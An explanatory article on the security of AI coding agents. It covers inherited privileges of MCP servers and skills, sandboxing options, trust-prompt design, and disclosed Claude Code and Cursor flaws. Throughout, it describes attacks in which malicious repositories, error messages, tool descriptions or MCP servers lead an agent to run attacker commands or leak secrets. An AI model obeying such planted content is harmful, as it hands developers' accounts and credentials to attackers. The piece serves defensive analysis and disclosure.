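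Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Those customers are companies, so the figure is not a share of developers. The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in its folder. That seems too pessimistic. By Markovic's account, Codex follows those instructions only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A harness could avoid saving that trust, as Claude Code already does for the home directory. People who use an agent to sort their downloads would then have to answer the trust prompt each time.

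Every agent in the main experiment resisted the error messages, but Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a demonstration in which Claude Code followed one. The demonstration was for 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI. They asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The project's package stopped with an error that told the user to run an initialization step. Claude Code ran the step, which fetched a command from outside the repository, and that command gave the attacker control of the developer's account.

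The two results are compatible. In the experiment by Bagmar and Saraf, the error message suggested a package that appeared nowhere in the README or the dependency file, and the transcripts show that the agents noticed this. In the 0din case, the setup notes called for the same step as the error message. Agents seem to reject an error message that conflicts with the project's documentation, but this does not protect them when the attacker has written both.

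It is a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate, but it does show that the pre-install check would let through the initialization step, which is not a package installation. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including scripts and whatever those scripts download. That would have exposed this attack to a careful reader, but it brings back the manual review that people hoped to avoid by using an agent.

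### Whether agents choose worse than people

None of these experiments had people do the same tasks. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge this and claim only that automation removes safeguards that sometimes work. People also miss bad sources and old versions, and few would unpack a package and read it first, as Opus did.

The best available comparison comes from ordinary software development. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a repository). Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. For each added or updated package, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

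| | Agents | People |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of those, a fixed version already existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of those, the fix needs a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (removed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people, and their choices were harder to repair because the fix more often required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break a program. But most of the difference in net effect comes from the vulnerabilities that people removed. Singla and colleagues do not know whether agents and people were doing similar work. Human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes, compared with fewer than two for agents, so people may have done more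 of the dedicated maintenance that fixes old vulnerabilities.

Bagmar and Saraf present their 270 failures as the explanation for these figures, but this is doubtful because the project in their experiment had already specified the version, whereas in a pull request the agent often chooses it. An agent will almost certainly install a vulnerable version that the project requires, but when agents change dependencies in real projects, about 97.5 percent of the versions they pick have no known vulnerability.

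Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would score agents on whether the finished program works, which software versions they choose, and whether they add unnecessary packages. This would allow a fair comparison between agents, but comparing them with people would also require developers to set up the same projects from the same documentation.

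## Privileges an agent and its add-ons inherit

An add-on can usually reach far more of the computer than it needs, whether a person or an agent chose it. Inherited privilege, which researchers also call ambient authority, is access that an agent or add-on has because it runs under the user's account, not because anyone specifically granted that access. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), an agent on a cloud machine may inherit credentials, the ability to run commands, network access and the power to change stored data.

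Granted privilege is access that someone deliberately gives, such as a token that lets a server read a team's tickets. Declared privilege is the access an add-on's author says it needs, and used privilege is the access it uses in a particular run. A skill that drafts release notes might declare that it reads files, open only the project's change history, and still be able to open the developer's tax records. If the skill becomes malicious, the possible damage depends on what it can reach, whatever its author declared.

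### How an add-on gets the user's access

A local MCP server gets its access in four steps:

1. The harness starts the server as an ordinary program under the developer's account.
2. The server may also receive environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to another and that sometimes contain keys.
3. When the server's code tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the developer's account may open it. It normally doesn't check whether this particular program has any reason to.
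4. The same applies when the server contacts a website or starts another program.

According to Anthropic, local MCP servers and hooks in Claude Code run with the user's full access. There are exceptions to such access, such as when macOS requires permission before one application controls another. The harness's permission rules determine whether the agent may call a server's tools. They don't control what the server's code does when it receives a call or between calls.

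To run a skill's script, the model issues a shell command through the harness, which can block it, prompt the user for approval or run it in a sandbox. If the harness does none of these, the script has the same access as the local server. Even without scripts, a skill's instructions can direct the agent to use the agent's own access. An agent that misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less authority is known as a "confused deputy".

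A remote MCP server runs on its operator's machine, so it inherits no privileges on the developer's laptop. It can still have broad access, because it receives whatever the agent sends and can use whatever its token allows. According to the US National Security Agency's *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026), users of the GitHub MCP server give it blanket access to act for them. Its tools may then read and write in all of a user's repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private content into a public one.

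Any server, local or remote, can also influence the agent through the text it supplies. The National Security Agency describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but the agent did, and the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages.

### What 6,309 skills could do

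Pandey and colleagues searched their 6,309 marketplace listings for malicious skills and also measured how much access even harmless skills involve. For the static measurement, the model that read each skill's files recorded the actions they supported, such as running shell commands. For the runtime measurement, the sandbox recorded programs, tool calls and network traffic while an agent ran the skill.

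| Capability | Evidence in the files | Recorded in the sandbox |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Run shell commands | 50% | 8% |
| Read files | 35% | Not reported separately |
| Write files | 31% | 41% |
| Use the network | 31% | 5% |
| Read credentials | 13% | 5% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the study classes as elevated. The runtime figures are mostly lower because a single session uses only a few of a skill's capabilities. The figure for file writing is higher, probably because the test agent writes files on its own. Most skills had no control run, so the sandbox figures can't separate the skill's behavior from the agent's. In the few cases with a control, the agent used the shell and read environment variables without the skill too.

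The skill format has an optional field for listing tools, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header used it. Of those, 59 percent left out something the files could do, 39 percent listed something the files didn't need (some did both), and 22 percent matched the files. Listings on ClawHub used the field more often than those on skillsmp, but 88 percent of ClawHub's declarations were incomplete, compared with 31 percent of skillsmp's.

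Even an accurate declaration wouldn't limit the skill, because the field lists tools that the agent may use without asking. The agent still has to ask before using any other tool, so listing an unnecessary one removes a prompt. The field also can't express access to credentials or environment variables, which a cautious user would probably most want to know about.

Pandey and colleagues say that installing a skill "grants authority", meaning that the skill can direct the agent from then on without the user confirming each action. The skill gets no access that the session didn't already have. The phrase is useful for explaining how copying a folder of text can change a computer's security, but it is slightly too strong because the harness may still ask the user to confirm the resulting tool calls.

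The capability figures are also estimates of what a skill is likely to do, not upper limits. A skill with no sign of shell use in its files could still lead the agent to use the shell after reading a web page. The figures are more useful for deciding what to review. For example, 397 listings combined credential access with network access, few enough for a marketplace to read by hand. Of the 1,621 listings with the most serious exposure, four in five had not received a malicious verdict, so a scanner that looks only for bad intent would pass them.

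Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company evaluated it. The sample also leaves out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

### Protections that phones and browsers have

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent with an operating system. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel (the core of the system, which controls access), and tools are the requests that programs make to the kernel. The comparison helps to locate what is missing:

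| Question | On a phone | With a typical agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Who is the principal, the party whose access the system checks? | Each app | The user's account, shared by the harness, scripts and local servers |
| What mediates access? | The operating system checks an app's permissions before it reaches protected data | The harness checks tool calls, but a local server's code goes straight to the operating system |
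| Which resources get protection from an add-on? | Contacts, location, other apps' data | Mostly those that the user's own account can't reach |

Phone apps declare their permissions in advance, and users must grant them before an app can use the protected features. Browser extensions have enforced permissions too. Pandey and colleagues point out that developers on those platforms tended to request too many permissions, because their software couldn't use any it hadn't requested. Skill authors have no such reason to list every permission. MCP doesn't fill the gap because, according to the National Security Agency, it has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts.

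Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three similar agents, and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. The attack that collected credentials failed on the other three, which all used some form of sandboxing. But none of the four agents kept users' data separate or blocked messages to strangers. All four also put the results of different tools into the same context, so one tool's output could influence the next.

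The study excludes coding agents because their makers control the environment more tightly. That is true of hosted sessions, but a local MCP server in Claude Code has the same problem of inherited access. Phone-style permissions would help, although Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of prompts and approve too much. Users also may not understand what they are granting.

### What setup can restrict

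Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. This principle is central to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1. The agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend lists of approved tools and versions, isolation, and increasing access gradually as people learn how the agent behaves.

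One of their scenarios shows how access accumulates. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

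A developer can limit an agent's access in several ways when setting it up:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands that write outside the project or contact unapproved sites | Most file reading; local MCP servers and hooks | Docker and most database clients don't work inside it |
| A sandbox or container around the whole harness | The same for file tools, local servers and hooks | The project itself and approved sites | Someone has to list every folder and site the agent needs |
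| A separate user account | Access to files private to the main account | Shared files and the network | The user has to move projects and logins across |
| A virtual machine or separate computer | Direct access to the user's own machine | Whatever the user copies or connects to it | The most setup work |
| A tool allowlist | Calls to unapproved tools | Anything an approved server's code does | New tools have to wait for approval |
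| Read-only access | Changes to the data | Reading and leaking it | The agent can't finish tasks that need an update |
| Settings enforced by an organization | Users or projects that loosen a rule | Lists that users may still extend | Exceptions go through an administrator |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and runs on Windows only through WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. Commands inside the sandbox can still read most of the computer, including credential files unless the user blocks them. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, so a developer who has turned it on may not have its protection. Administrators can configure Claude Code to exit instead.

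A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unlimited network access could send out private keys, while one with unlimited file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leave.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, that can enclose the whole harness or a single MCP server. For the strongest separation, it recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Anthropic's hosted sessions run in a virtual machine and need no setup.

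An organization can make some of these choices compulsory. The built-in sandbox is the only isolation that Claude Code can enforce. To require containers, a company needs device-management software that stops people from running Claude Code outside them. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, users can't override an administrator's rule that denies an action, but they can widen what the sandbox may read. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents this, but an administrator has to know about it and turn it on.

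### One ticket server, two installations

Suppose a team uses a ticket-tracking MCP server that runs on each developer's laptop, unlike Linear's own server, which is remote. In the default installation, the harness starts the server under the developer's account, with a token that can read and change all the team's tickets.

In the restricted installation, the server runs in its own sandbox. It can't read the developer's home directory or projects, and it can contact only the tracker. Its token is read-only and covers one project. An attacker who took control of the server's code could reach the following:

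| Resource | Default access | Restricted access |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tickets | Read and change all the team's tickets | Read the tickets in one project |
| Files on the laptop | Anything the developer's account can open, including other projects | Only the server's own files |
| Other credentials | Keys and logins in files the account can read | None on the laptop |
| Network | Any website, and company services the laptop can reach | The tracker |
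| Harness settings | Read and change the developer's own settings | None |
| The agent | Return misleading text that the agent may follow | The same |

The sandbox is needed to stop an attacker from searching the laptop, and the narrower token is needed to stop them from altering every ticket. A tool allowlist that blocks the "delete ticket" tool would stop the agent from deleting a ticket by mistake, but it wouldn't stop a compromised server that holds a full token.

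Under the restricted installation, the agent can no longer close tickets or post comments. A developer could do that by hand or connect a separate server with write access when needed. The restriction also requires the tracker to offer a token with narrow permissions, which some services don't. The server can still send misleading text to the agent, so the agent's own access needs limits too.

### Whether a useful agent needs broad access

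Many developers would say that an agent needs broad access to be useful. People use agents to avoid planning each step, and nobody can know at setup which files or sites a future task will need. Anthropic lists Docker, database clients and some uses of Git among the things that fail in its sandbox, and these failures affect everyday programming. Claude Code can offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a developer who sees that offer ten times in a morning may well switch the sandbox off.

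Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested the drawbacks of restrictions in a small experiment with GPT-5.1. An agent carried out each of four kinds of task ten times with no restrictions and ten times with a defense chosen for that task.

| Problem | Defense | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| More powerful tools than the task needs | Tool allowlist | 40% to 0% | 70% to 60% |
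| Hostile instructions in a file | Content filter | 90% to 50% | 100% to 100% |
| Secrets in the environment | Removing them | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| A script that leaks secrets | Policy check | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |

The drop in completed tasks was one run in ten, which could easily be chance. But the experiment is weak evidence against the objection, because Goel designed the tasks and knew which access they didn't need. It shows that removing unneeded access can have little effect on how many tasks an agent completes, but not how often developers can tell in advance which access is unneeded.

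Least privilege is much more realistic for add-ons than for the agent that uses them. A coding agent may need to edit any file in a project and run a wide range of programs, but an add-on such as a ticket server never needs the developer's private keys. It has access to them only because of how the operating system assigns privileges, not because anyone decided it needed them. Restricting add-ons therefore usually takes little away from the agent.

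The agent's own access can also change after the first day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend starting with a small set of permissions, expanding it as results justify, and issuing short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. This reduces the need to predict what the agent will require later, but it adds interruptions and setup decisions.

The objection is strongest for a personal assistant that reads email, searches the web and sends replies. It has to access private data, read untrusted text and communicate with outsiders, and an attacker can combine those three abilities to steal data. Splitting the work between agents with different access would help but make the assistant less convenient. The six agencies would avoid the problem by using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That rule is defensible for a government department, but it would exclude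 much of what people already use agents for, including work on private source code.

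## What a trust prompt asks and what the user consents to

Anthropic holds that a developer who presses Enter at Claude Code's trust prompt has accepted the project's whole configuration. Whether they really agreed to all of it depends on what the prompt showed them and what had already happened when it appeared.

### Four conditions for consent

Pressing Enter gives the harness permission in a technical sense. It also amounts to consent if four conditions hold:

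- Nothing takes effect before the answer. If a project's program is already running when the prompt appears, the user has no decision left to make.
- The prompt says what will happen. A developer who reads it should be able to predict which programs will start and roughly what they can reach.
- The answer covers only that. Trusting one folder shouldn't approve a different folder.
- Refusing is practical. A user who says no should still be able to do something useful, such as reading the code with the project's configuration switched off.

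These conditions resemble informed consent in medicine, where a patient must know what a procedure involves and be free to decline it. A tester can check whether anything started before the user answered the prompt by watching which programs run. How much detail a prompt should include is a matter of judgment, because a full list of what a project can do would be too long to read.

### Two flaws in Claude Code in 2025

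*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes one flaw in what the trust prompt said and another in when it took effect. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for Check Point, which sells security products, but Anthropic acknowledged both flaws in its advisories.

The first flaw involved hooks. Anyone who can change a repository can add them to its settings. In July 2025, the trust prompt warned about reading files and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission." During ordinary work, Claude Code asked for permission again before running a shell command, and Donenfeld and Vanunu expected it to do the same for a hook. When they accepted the prompt in a test project whose hook opened the calculator, the calculator opened immediately, without another prompt.

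The hook correctly waited for the user's answer, but the prompt had led the user to expect another question. Anthropic fixed this with a clearer warning. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), an entry in a public advisory database, explains that the old text did not properly tell users that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation.

The new warning also covered the risk that a project's MCP configuration could run commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked for a way to bypass the prompt. Claude Code had settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, which teams used to give new colleagues the same tools without manual setup. The project could contain those settings, and Claude Code applied them at startup. In the test, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed this by making the servers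 wait for the user's approval, regardless of the project's settings.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| :- | :- |
| July 21 | Check Point reports the hooks flaw |
| August 26 | Anthropic completes the new warning |
| August 29 | Anthropic publishes an advisory about the hooks flaw |
| September 3 | Check Point reports that MCP servers can start before the answer |
| September 22 | Anthropic fixes the order |
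| October 3 | Anthropic publishes the MCP flaw as CVE-2025-59536 |

CVE-2025-59536 covers only the MCP flaw. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), describes code that ran before the user accepted the prompt and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. An assessment added to the record on October 3 lists no known exploitation. Check Point published its account in February 2026, after Anthropic had also fixed a third flaw that could expose the user's API key before they answered the prompt.

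The August fix is less durable than the September fix. It changed the prompt's wording, but hooks still ran after the user said yes once, so a later rewrite of the prompt could weaken the fix without any change to the code that runs hooks. The September fix changed what Claude Code does, and a tester can check that it still works.

### Prompts that failed to appear or covered too much

Later advisories describe similar mistakes. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code could run a project's code before the user answered the trust prompt, because it checked which version of the package manager Yarn was installed. Yarn reads the project's settings when it starts, and those settings can name code to load. Even a version check can therefore break the rule that nothing takes effect before the user answers.

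GitLab reports another case, in which a project could specify the mode that skips permission prompts. Claude Code then skipped the trust prompt as well, so the user saw neither prompt.

A third advisory concerns trust that spread from one folder to another. Git, the tool that tracks changes to a project, lets one repository have several working folders. Claude Code used a file in the repository to determine which folders belonged together, but did not check the file's contents. A malicious repository could therefore appear to be part of a project the user already trusted, and its hooks would run without a prompt. According to GitLab, the attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder, which makes the flaw harder to use against strangers.

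Anthropic fixed all three, and nobody defended the behavior. People agree much less about prompts that appear on time but omit something important.

### TrustFall and the prompts of four agents

In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, a report on four command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It found that in all four, accepting a folder could also start the MCP servers that the project defined. These servers started as ordinary programs with the developer's access, before the model had done anything. Pressing Enter once was enough because each agent had preselected the answer that granted trust.

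In Claude Code, the project also had to contain the settings that approve its servers in advance, which are the same settings involved in the 2025 flaw. After the September fix, they no longer took effect before the user answered the trust prompt, but they still did once the user had accepted the folder.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? | Preselected answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
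| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI does best on disclosure. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it scans the folder before showing the trust prompt. The prompt lists the project's commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings, and it flags dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. A user who declines can still work in a restricted mode, in which Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool call.

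Google's version has weaknesses too. One of the answers lets the user trust the parent folder, which approves every project inside it, including any the user downloads later. According to the August 2026 documentation, the feature is disabled by default, so some Gemini CLI users may never see this prompt, the best of the four. Adversa doesn't mention whether it had to turn the feature on.

A list of servers also helps less than it seems to, because the project chooses the names. Adversa points out that an attacker would pick an ordinary one, such as "linter". A developer would need to know what program the entry starts to judge it, and many would still have to look the program up.

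Like some command-line tools, VS Code asks users a broad trust question. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, the MCP servers that a project defines inherit the trust that the user gave the project. Microsoft advises people to review the files that define these servers before they trust a repository, which leaves users to find out for themselves what they are consenting to.

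### The warning that Claude Code dropped

Adversa says that Claude Code had a better prompt before version 2.1. The earlier prompt warned that a project's MCP configuration could execute code and offered three options: accept everything, accept the folder with MCP switched off, or refuse. The later prompt asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It didn't mention MCP or offer to leave the servers off.

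The evidence for this claim is good, since Adversa published images of both prompts, and Donenfeld and Vanunu had independently described the explicit MCP warning in 2025. The change made two of the four conditions harder to meet because it gave the user less information and removed the middle option.

The new prompt still mentioned executing files, unlike the wording Anthropic corrected in August 2025. But the word "here" is misleading. A developer could reasonably take it to mean that the effects stay inside the folder, when an MCP server can read whatever the developer's account can open.

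### Pipelines with nobody to ask

Many teams run agents on servers that automatically build and test each proposed change to a project, where nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. Adversa reports that Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub skips the prompt and automatically enables the project's MCP servers. In a test on its own repository, Adversa planted a fake secret, and the project's MCP server sent it out along with the machine's other environment variables.

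Anthropic's documentation confirms that in non-interactive runs, Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without asking because it can't show the approval prompt. The pipeline's owner can block particular servers or tell Claude Code to ignore the project's settings, but has to know in advance that this is necessary.

Gemini CLI instead stops with an error if the folder-trust feature is on and nobody has trusted the folder. The owner can override this with a flag or an environment variable, so the decision is at least deliberate.

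Whoever set up the pipeline arguably consented to the agent that day, but they couldn't know what later changes would contain, and some of those changes may come from strangers. That consent is therefore much broader than what a developer gives for a single folder. The damage depends on what the machine can reach. By default, GitHub withholds stored secrets from pipelines that run on a stranger's copy of a repository, though teams can make them available. Adversa recommends running Claude Code only on changes that someone has reviewed and keeping production credentials off the machines that run it.

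### What Anthropic and Adversa disagree about

Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. By Adversa's account, Anthropic considers the trust prompt to be the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so a user who answers "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to all of it, including the MCP servers. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user answered, and the boundary is working as intended if code runs only afterward. Adversa is a party to the dispute, and Anthropic did not respond to Help Net Security's request for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

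Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't consent to what they haven't been shown. It argues that a reasonable developer takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code in the folder, and does not expect a program to start immediately with access to private keys elsewhere on the computer.

Adversa also argues that Anthropic treats similar dangers inconsistently. In May, if a project asked for the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with exit preselected. A project that approved its own MCP servers triggered no such warning. Adversa considers the MCP setting more dangerous because a server's code runs as soon as the server starts, while skipping permission prompts has an effect only when the model decides to use a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and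 that the warning is an additional layer of protection rather than evidence of a missing boundary elsewhere.

Anthropic has the better argument on classification, because a vulnerability normally means that software fails to do what its makers intended, and here it did what they intended. Adversa is more convincing on consent. The strongest support for its view is an advisory Anthropic published in August 2025 about a prompt whose only fault was that it might not have been clear to the user. By that standard, unclear wording can be a security flaw even when nothing runs early. Anthropic could answer that the current prompt mentions execution, which the 2025 prompt did not do clearly, but that doesn't address what the code can reach.

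Adversa proposes three changes: ignore MCP approvals that come from inside a project, show a separate MCP prompt with "no" preselected, and ask about each new server by name. Ignoring the project's approvals would fix most of the problem and add a modest amount of work, since each team member would have to approve the shared servers once. Organizations can already turn off these approvals through settings that a project can't override, but Adversa's chief technology officer told Help Net Security that his company rarely sees anyone do so.

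### What has changed since May 2026

According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code ignores a project's approval of its own MCP servers in a folder the user hasn't trusted. This implies that the approval takes effect once the user trusts the folder. If so, a project can still suppress Claude Code's separate approval prompt for those servers, and the situation Adversa described remains possible. The documentation doesn't give the date when Claude Code gained that prompt.

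Claude Code has closed some related gaps. Since version 2.1.207, it normally waits for trust before it applies MCP approvals from the personal settings file inside a project. It also now ignores a project's request to skip permission prompts, where it previously showed the red warning, so the two kinds of setting now differ more than they did in May. According to Anthropic, Claude Code began on November 6 to require a separate trust answer before folders that a user adds to a session can register plugin marketplaces.

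Other changes removed approval prompts. Since November 9, add-ons called mods, which Claude can write for Claude Code during a session, have turned on without a prompt in auto mode, the default. In late October, Anthropic also removed the prompt for settings that an organization sends to its members. That change is easier to justify because the decision is the organization's to make.

For Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, the comparison rests on Adversa's tests in May, and either prompt may have changed since.

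### The case for a single broad question

A software project's build scripts and tests run under the developer's account, with or without an agent, and any of them could steal a private key. If the developer is going to run that code anyway, approving each MCP server separately adds little protection, and it may even do harm by suggesting that the project is safe once its servers are off. On this view, the developer only needs to decide whether to trust the people who wrote the project, which is almost exactly what Claude Code asks.

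Asking a single question also takes less of the user's attention. People who see many prompts learn to dismiss them, so each new question can make the others less effective. Anthropic lists prompt fatigue among the problems that Claude Code's permission system has to reduce, so it lets users and organizations pre-approve safe commands. Adversa sees the same problem and describes the current prompt as one that developers click through dozens of times a week.

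The argument is weakest for people who haven't decided whether to run the project. A developer may open an unfamiliar repository in an agent to find out what the code does. Reading the code is very different from starting its programs, and a prompt that covers both makes the developer decide whether to trust the project before having a basis for the decision. Gemini CLI's restricted mode suits this case well, as does Codex CLI's practice of skipping an untrusted project's configuration.

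Fatigue is also a reason to ask fewer questions, but a harness can do that without giving less information in each one. Gemini CLI asks one question and still lists what the project will start. A harness could also show a short question for a project that contains only code and a stronger warning for one that would start programs immediately. Developers would then see the stronger warning less often, and only when it applied to the project they were opening.

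### How people answer permission questions

The best evidence on itemized prompts comes from phones. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android then showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

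A longer prompt is unlikely to solve the problem. Most people neither read nor understood Android's permission list, even though it at least formally disclosed what would happen. Developers probably know more about files and programs than the average phone user, but they are also in a hurry to start work.

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) examined what apps did after people had accepted such a list. Thirty-six people used modified phones that recorded, for a week, when apps used protected data, and then answered questions about particular occasions. At least 80 percent of them would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. They often objected to requests that seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. Their acceptance of the whole list at installation was a poor guide to what they wanted in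 particular cases.

That finding is evidence against treating one broad approval as consent to every part of a project. Asking every time would not have worked either, because apps requested data far too often. Wijesekera and colleagues instead hoped that phones could learn when to ask the user.

People have heeded browser warnings more often than SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* suggests. The article compares Claude Code's prompt to a Chrome security warning, which it says almost everyone allows, but it gives no source. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a website's encryption certificate and 33 percent of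 Firefox's.

People therefore do stop for some warnings, and the large difference between the two browsers suggests that design matters, although their users may differ too. The comparison with trust prompts is limited, however, because a browser shows a malware warning only when it has reason to suspect the site, whereas a trust prompt appears for every new folder, and nearly all of those are harmless. Developers who have accepted a hundred safe projects have little reason to read the next prompt carefully.

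Figures for agents are scarcer. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably what the user wanted, so a 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without thinking. It would be more useful to know how often people approve requests they should refuse, which a company could measure by planting harmless imitations of bad requests. The 93 percent also covers actions during work, when the user can see what the agent is trying to do. People who are asked to trust a folder have less information, because the work hasn't started.

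If most people accept whatever a prompt offers, its preselected answer and what accepting it allows matter more than its exact wording. A harness could trust the folder but leave the project's MCP servers off, asking about them only when the agent first needs one. Developers would then see the question only if a server was needed, when they could tell what it was for.

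## What happens to an approval when the approved software changes

A developer answers a trust prompt about software as it is that day, but the harness may keep using the answer for months. During that time, the software's author may release a new version, a colleague may edit the project's settings, or a stranger may take over the address the software comes from. Whether the old answer still protects the developer depends on what the harness stored with it.

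### What an approval should record

An approval is a stored record of a decision. A complete record would include what the user approved, the version, the permitted use and how long the approval lasts. For example, a developer might approve version 2.4 of a ticket server for reading one project's tickets until the end of the year.

Few approvals record exactly what was approved, and each missing detail widens the approval. Claude Code's saved trust decision, for example, identifies a repository but not a version, so it covers all versions, including future ones.

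Many harnesses use a scheme called trust on first use. The classic example is SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The first time a user connects to a computer, SSH shows a fingerprint of that computer's cryptographic key and prompts the user to accept or reject it. If the user accepts, SSH saves the key. On later connections, SSH continues silently if the computer's key matches the saved one and stops with a warning if it doesn't.

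Trust on first use gives little protection the first time, because most users have nothing to compare the fingerprint with. It protects them mainly through later comparisons, which detect a changed fingerprint and don't interrupt the user otherwise. A harness that saves the user's approval without making these comparisons avoids repeated prompts but loses most of the protection.

### Hashes and the rule for reusing an approval

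A harness can compare software using the same kind of cryptographic hash used in signatures. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so comparing their hashes shows whether two files are identical.

Let H be the hash function, s₀ the software the user approved, and s the software that is about to run. The harness stores H(s₀) and follows this rule:

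run s only if H(s) = H(s₀)

If the two hashes differ, the harness refuses to run the software or asks the user again.

The rule works only if the stored hash covers everything that determines what the software does, including its scripts, settings and written instructions. The harness also has to compute H(s) from the files it is about to run, instead of assuming that it received the files it requested. Even then, a match proves only that the software hasn't changed since the user approved it, so if the user approved malware, the rule lets the same malware run every time.

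Pinning limits installation to the version that was reviewed. Git identifies each saved snapshot of a repository, called a commit, by a hash. A marketplace can review one commit and list its hash as the only version to install. Red Hat Developer (2026) explains in its advice on Claude Code plugins that, without a pin, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. A malicious commit left on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterward.

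### An approval tied to a name

In 2025, Cursor stored its approval of an MCP server under the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) call the resulting flaw MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*. All three work for Check Point, the security company that also reported the flaws in Claude Code's trust prompt.

A project's settings list each MCP server by name, together with the program that Cursor should start. Cursor required the developer's approval once for each new server. If someone later replaced the program but kept the name, Cursor started the new program without further approval every time the developer opened the project. The program ran with the developer's own access.

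To exploit this, an attacker needed write access to a repository the victim already used, perhaps through a colleague's stolen account. An attacker with that access could arguably put malicious code in the project's build scripts instead, but those run only when a developer builds the program, and many teams review changes to them first. Cursor ran the replacement program as soon as the developer opened the project, because the developer had approved the original.

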